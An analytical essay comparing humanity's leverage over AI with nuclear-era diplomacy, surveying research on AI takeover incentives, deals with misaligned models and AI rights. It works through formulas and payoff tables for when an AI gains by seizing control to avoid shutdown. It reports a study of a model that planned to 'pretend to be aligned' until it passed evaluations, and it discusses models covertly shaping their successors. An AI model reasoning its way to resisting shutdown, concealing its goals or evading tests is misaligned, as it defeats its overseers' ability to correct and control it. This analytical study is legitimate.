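Washington could not change Stalin's aims or replace him with someone more agreeable. AI developers choose what a model learns from, and they can retrain it, test thousands of copies and switch it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that a model is its owner's property and that the authorities would support the owner if the model resisted. They expect companies to use this power freely, because a model whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth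 much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent.

Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors was the main obstacle to the Baruch Plan, but nobody needs an AI model's consent to test it. President George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan. Bush meant to carry out most of the withdrawal whatever Gorbachev did, and developers can likewise do much of their safety work without an agreement.

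Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima is still a useful warning, because a power to destroy gives the other party a reason to escape it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humanity's ability to turn AI off would be the main reason for a takeover by superintelligent AI. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns this reasoning into a formula. An AI receives a reward r in every period it runs, values each period's reward at γ times that of the period before, and faces a probability p of permanent shutdown in each period. Seizing control costs it C and the first period's reward, but ends the risk. It gains by seizing control if

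γr / (1 − γ) − C > r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, the left side is 99r − C and the right side is about 50r, so seizing control is better unless C exceeds about 49 periods of reward. If γ is 0.9 and p is unchanged, the left side is at most 9r and the right side is about 9.2r, so seizing control is worse even if C is zero. If there is no risk of shutdown, seizing control is never better.

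Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI with γ at 0.99 would need more than a 51 per cent chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. An AI that cannot keep a power station running without people will usually have a lower chance. But the model leaves out what an AI might gain besides safety, such as more computers to pursue its goals.

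### The holders are ending their own advantage

The United States lost its atomic monopoly when the Soviet Union built a bomb, whereas people are ending their own advantage over AI because automation is profitable. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that regulation and habit will do little to delay automation in the AI industry, because it is not a heavily regulated consumer business and the people in it like new technology. If a supplier automates too slowly, an AI company can take over the supplier's work.

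*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes similar pressure across the whole economy. A company can copy software for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules. Once people expect machines to do a job, fewer learn it, which makes automation more necessary.

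The United States also gave up some of its advantage voluntarily when it founded Intelsat, but it got other countries' cooperation in return. When a company automates a chip factory, it lowers its own costs but reduces everyone's leverage over AI, and nobody has bargained for anything in exchange for that leverage. The company's decision is closer to David Edelstein's account of leaders who help a rising state because trade with it is profitable now.

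As in the numerical war model, gradual shifts in power still leave more room for agreement than sudden ones. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. He worries especially about abilities that appear abruptly when developers train a model with more computing power. Americans could slow Stalin's bomb programme only from outside, for instance by buying up uranium, whereas people have more direct control over the pace of AI development, provided they can agree on one.

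### Nobody can decide for everyone

Truman could decide on his own whether to use the atomic bomb. Nobody has that authority over the work that keeps AI running, which is spread across many companies, countries and trades. A chipmaker or power company that withheld its services would lose money while its competitors carried on. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force once AI can replace the strikers. They also expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

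Private decisions could also be dangerous because, as Salib and Goldstein note, a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned model while everyone shares the risk that the model fights back. Competition may therefore make a company careless about provoking a dangerous model, as well as reluctant to give up a useful one.

Churchill and the Admiralty dealt with a similar problem by imposing common rules on the use of Ultra. They could do so because they were in charge of the people using it, whereas no government has that authority over the whole AI industry.

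Control of a scarce input is the nearest substitute. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on controlling uranium because every bomb programme needed it, and Hatz finds that several researchers want to control advanced AI chips in the same way. Chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, but they are harder to detect than radioactive material. Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it, so controlling chips works better for slowing the development of new systems than for recalling existing ones.

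### Dependence runs both ways

In 1946 the United States did not rely on Soviet factories for anything important. Switching off AI, by contrast, would cause more disruption as hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on it, so people might become unwilling to do it even if they still could.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

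In the milder of two outcomes that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people remain prosperous but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. The early stages could look like success. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

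The step from economic weakness to political weakness is the least certain part of this argument. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, but this is weak evidence about a state that needs nobody's work, because pensioners live in states that still need other people's. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

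America's reliance on Russian reactor fuel suggests that keeping an alternative makes it easier to stop buying from a supplier. For AI, this would mean paying for trained staff and manual procedures that look wasteful while the AI works. Few companies would do this unless governments required it.

### Hidden abilities and missing milestones

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that the United States had a new advantage. An AI system could become able to oppose people, or stop needing them, without any comparable event to reveal the change.

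Goldstein argues that war is more likely when two sides disagree about who would win, and that people and AI would have unusual trouble agreeing. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not show how likely it would be to win a war, and models often behave unexpectedly in new situations. People and AI have also never fought a war that either could learn from. Many people may also assume that AI will always be a docile tool, and so see nothing to negotiate about.

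An AI whose owners might retrain it would have reason to understate its strength, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned model to see whether it would conceal its goals. The model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed every evaluation. The experiment shows that such concealment is possible, but not how common it is in models not trained to be misaligned.

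Two lessons from the Cold War still apply. The vague forecasts of the Soviet bomb show why it would help to define AI milestones in advance, and satellite photographs did more to settle the missile gap than years of guesses about Soviet intentions. But a model, unlike a missile being photographed, may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Its dependence on people should be easier to observe than its aims, because inspectors can count the workers in a chip factory and test how the factory runs without some of them.

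### A model's own closing window

States usually decline over years, but a company may replace an AI model within months. *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers a misaligned model with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a model has little time to act, because its owner will soon replace it with a more capable one.

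The model might rely on the chance that its successor will share its goals or reward it for its help. It might also secretly influence the successor's training. Redwood Research considers all of these poor options. The model's developer failed to align it, and the model may be no better at aligning its successor, especially if it has to work in secret.

A misaligned model might therefore prefer to deal with people. It would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the model's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its promises. The model could then decide how to spend it, for example on a cause it favoured or on more computing time for itself.

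Ukraine was in a similar position in 1994. Its warheads were ageing, and it could trade them only while they still had value. Russia later broke its side of the bargain, and people might likewise break a bargain with an AI model.

Waiting can also make a bargain impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out, so they must be made before people have had time to reflect on them properly.

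### Could either side keep its promises?

Goldstein argues that the same commitment problem that can drive a declining state to war could also keep people and AI from reaching a bargain. Even an agreement about an off-switch would change the balance of power, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute.

The two sides would also lack the shared limits that sometimes restrain human wars. Countries can spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI a territory, perhaps Antarctica. That might create a clear border, but it would also give AI a place to build the industry it needs to become independent.

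Salib and Goldstein use invented numbers to model a conflict between people and misaligned AI of roughly human ability. In their model, an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by AI means permanently disempowering people.

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

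Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

Dependence is one reason the payoffs might differ from those in the table. Suppose an AI that attacked would lose the workers it needs and get only 2,000 instead of 5,000. It would then prefer peace if it were sure people would not attack. But people would still gain by attacking, so the AI would have to expect an attack, and both would still fight. If people also got only 2,000 from attacking, because they would lose the AI's work, peace could last if each side trusted the other. People who can easily replace one model with another do not face that loss.

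A legal right not to be shut down is at best a partial solution to the problem. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right gives an obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 and leaves people 3,500, so the AI no longer gains by rebelling. This works only if a one-sided human attack was originally worth more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. People would also be tempted to abolish the right later, because it reduces their payoff. A contract not to fight would be no better, since a serious breach would leave nobody to sue.

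Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a medical treatment in exchange for computing power. Courts could enforce each small exchange, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. This is more convincing than one sweeping promise, but Salib and Goldstein concede that a sufficiently powerful AI would neither need the trade nor fear a war. An AI could also use its earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, but people might be unable to enforce the condition by the time it mattered. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) identifies an enforcement problem on both sides, since AI today has no means of dealing with people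 who break agreements, and people could not enforce terms on AI that had surpassed them.

*Against Coercion* proposes giving AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs. This promise would be harder to break because people would have given away much of their leverage. It would also be harder to correct a mistake if the AI's goals turned out to be harmful.

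The deals proposed by Redwood Research require less of both sides. The company can hand over the money in advance, and people can verify a reported security flaw immediately. But developers often tell models false things in tests, so a model would have reason to doubt an offer. Redwood Research suggests that companies adopt a marker that only they can produce, and never lie to a model when the marker is present. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* concentrates on deals that a few developers, researchers or funders could start themselves, without needing everyone to agree.

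None of these schemes would help much against AI far more capable than people. *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online introduction to Goldstein's paper, compares that case to ants facing humans, where working out how to negotiate would be a small part of what the ants needed to survive.

### Lessons from nuclear history

The 43 works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. These subjects mostly concern how people compete over a technology or govern it, so the works are more useful for understanding one country's lead over another than for understanding people's leverage over AI.

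Toby Ord warns that AI projects would leak ideas, as the wartime bomb project did. His warning applies to both kinds of advantage, because leaks would leave a leader little time to make powerful AI safe. The danger may be greater with AI, because a thief who stole a trained model would need only suitable computers to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories after its spies stole bomb designs.

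Besides the breadth of AI's uses, critics of the comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect, a point Hatz cites from Stewart. Private companies also lead its development, and governments do not agree about its risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. These are good reasons not to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can account for uranium but could not account for every copy of a program, though they are weaker reasons to give up on verification. Baker, another researcher in the review, thinks verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

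Even a failed comparison can be useful, as Hatz argues. Boudreaux, for example, contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no similar shared idea of what stability in AI would mean.

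The comparison is even weaker when the other party is the AI itself. Moscow and Washington could make treaties because each expected the other to exist in ten years and neither could alter the other's aims. A company can replace or retrain a model soon after making a deal with it, and the new version may have different aims from the one that agreed to the deal. Nuclear treaties are therefore a better guide to agreements between governments about AI than to agreements with AI.
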